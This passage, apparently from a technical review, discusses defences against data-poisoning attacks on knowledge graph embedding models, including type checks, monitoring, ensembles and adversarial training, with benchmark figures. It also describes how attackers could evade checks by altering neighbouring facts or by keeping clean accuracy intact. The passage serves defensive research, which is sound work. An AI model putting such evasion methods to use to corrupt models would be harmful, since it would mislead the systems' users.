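Checking entity types is simpler and should catch many of the published attacks. CRIAGE's additions mostly link the target's tail entity to a relation meant for another type of entity, and one composition attack gave a film a headquarters in "Male". But a type check would accept (Alice, works with, Karl), the addition in the fraud example. A stricter screen could reject triples that would lead to doubtful conclusions under a known rule, but it would also block true evidence for surprising facts. Monitoring overall accuracy may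 also miss attacks, since *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes one that needs no knowledge of the model, makes semantically plausible changes and preserves accuracy on clean triples.

An attacker can also avoid checks on the target's own entities by changing facts about their neighbours. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of facts to check grows exponentially with distance from the target. However, these indirect changes are much weaker. On WN18, deleting five triples per target indirectly lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.35, while deleting one directly lowered it to 0.11. Checking only the facts around important entities would therefore still make an attack considerably harder.

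### Redundant evidence, ensembles and adversarial training

The results on FB15k-237 suggest that a fact with several independent sources of support is hard to suppress. Adding the conclusions of known rules to the training data could create more support. However, if an attacker has planted a rule body, this would also add the rule's false conclusion.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose adversarial training, ensembles and formal robustness certificates as defences, but test none of them. An ensemble would train several models on different parts of the graph and combine their predictions. If the parts don't overlap, a planted triple can mislead only one model. But a genuine triple would also reach only one model, and many targets in WN18RR depend on a single reversed triple. With five parts, four of the five models would never see that triple, so the ensemble would lose many correct inferences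 from symmetry while resisting false ones.

Adversarial training against poisoning would face a similar conflict if it limited how much any single triple could change a prediction. Existing adversarial methods for embeddings, such as the one in *KBGAN*, instead generate harder negatives to improve accuracy on clean data.

### Does the scoring function make a model more robust?

In *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?*, Chakraborty, Dahal and colleagues (2025) tested the robustness of their own model, RelatE, which combines angles with a separate scaling part. They changed the training data in five ways: adding random triples, deleting true ones, reversing relations, swapping relations, and adding false triples with plausible entity types. On average, Hits@10 fell by 19.1% for RelatE, 24.0% for RotatE and 32.8% for TransE.

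These tests measure resistance to noise, not to changes chosen to exploit a particular model's weaknesses, so the models could rank differently under a targeted attack. The results also don't show that relying less on patterns makes a model more robust. The angle part of RelatE's score sums terms of the form |sin((h + r − t)/2)|, where h, r and t are angles. Each term is half the distance RotatE would compute for entity coordinates of length 1, so this part follows the same rules as RotatE for symmetry, inversion and composition.

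RelatE's results on clean data show why a defence should report accuracy for each pattern as well as overall. On FB15k-237, where the reverse of a test fact is never in the training set, RelatE's MRR is nearly the same as RotatE's (0.339 against 0.338). On WN18RR, its MRR is 0.239 against RotatE's 0.476, a gap that Chakraborty and colleagues attribute mainly to symmetric relations. Kim and Kim's PogRE has a milder trade-off. It limits how far a pattern with few instances can spread, which might also limit a planted pattern, but it scored lower than CompoundE on rare but true patterns in FB15k-237.
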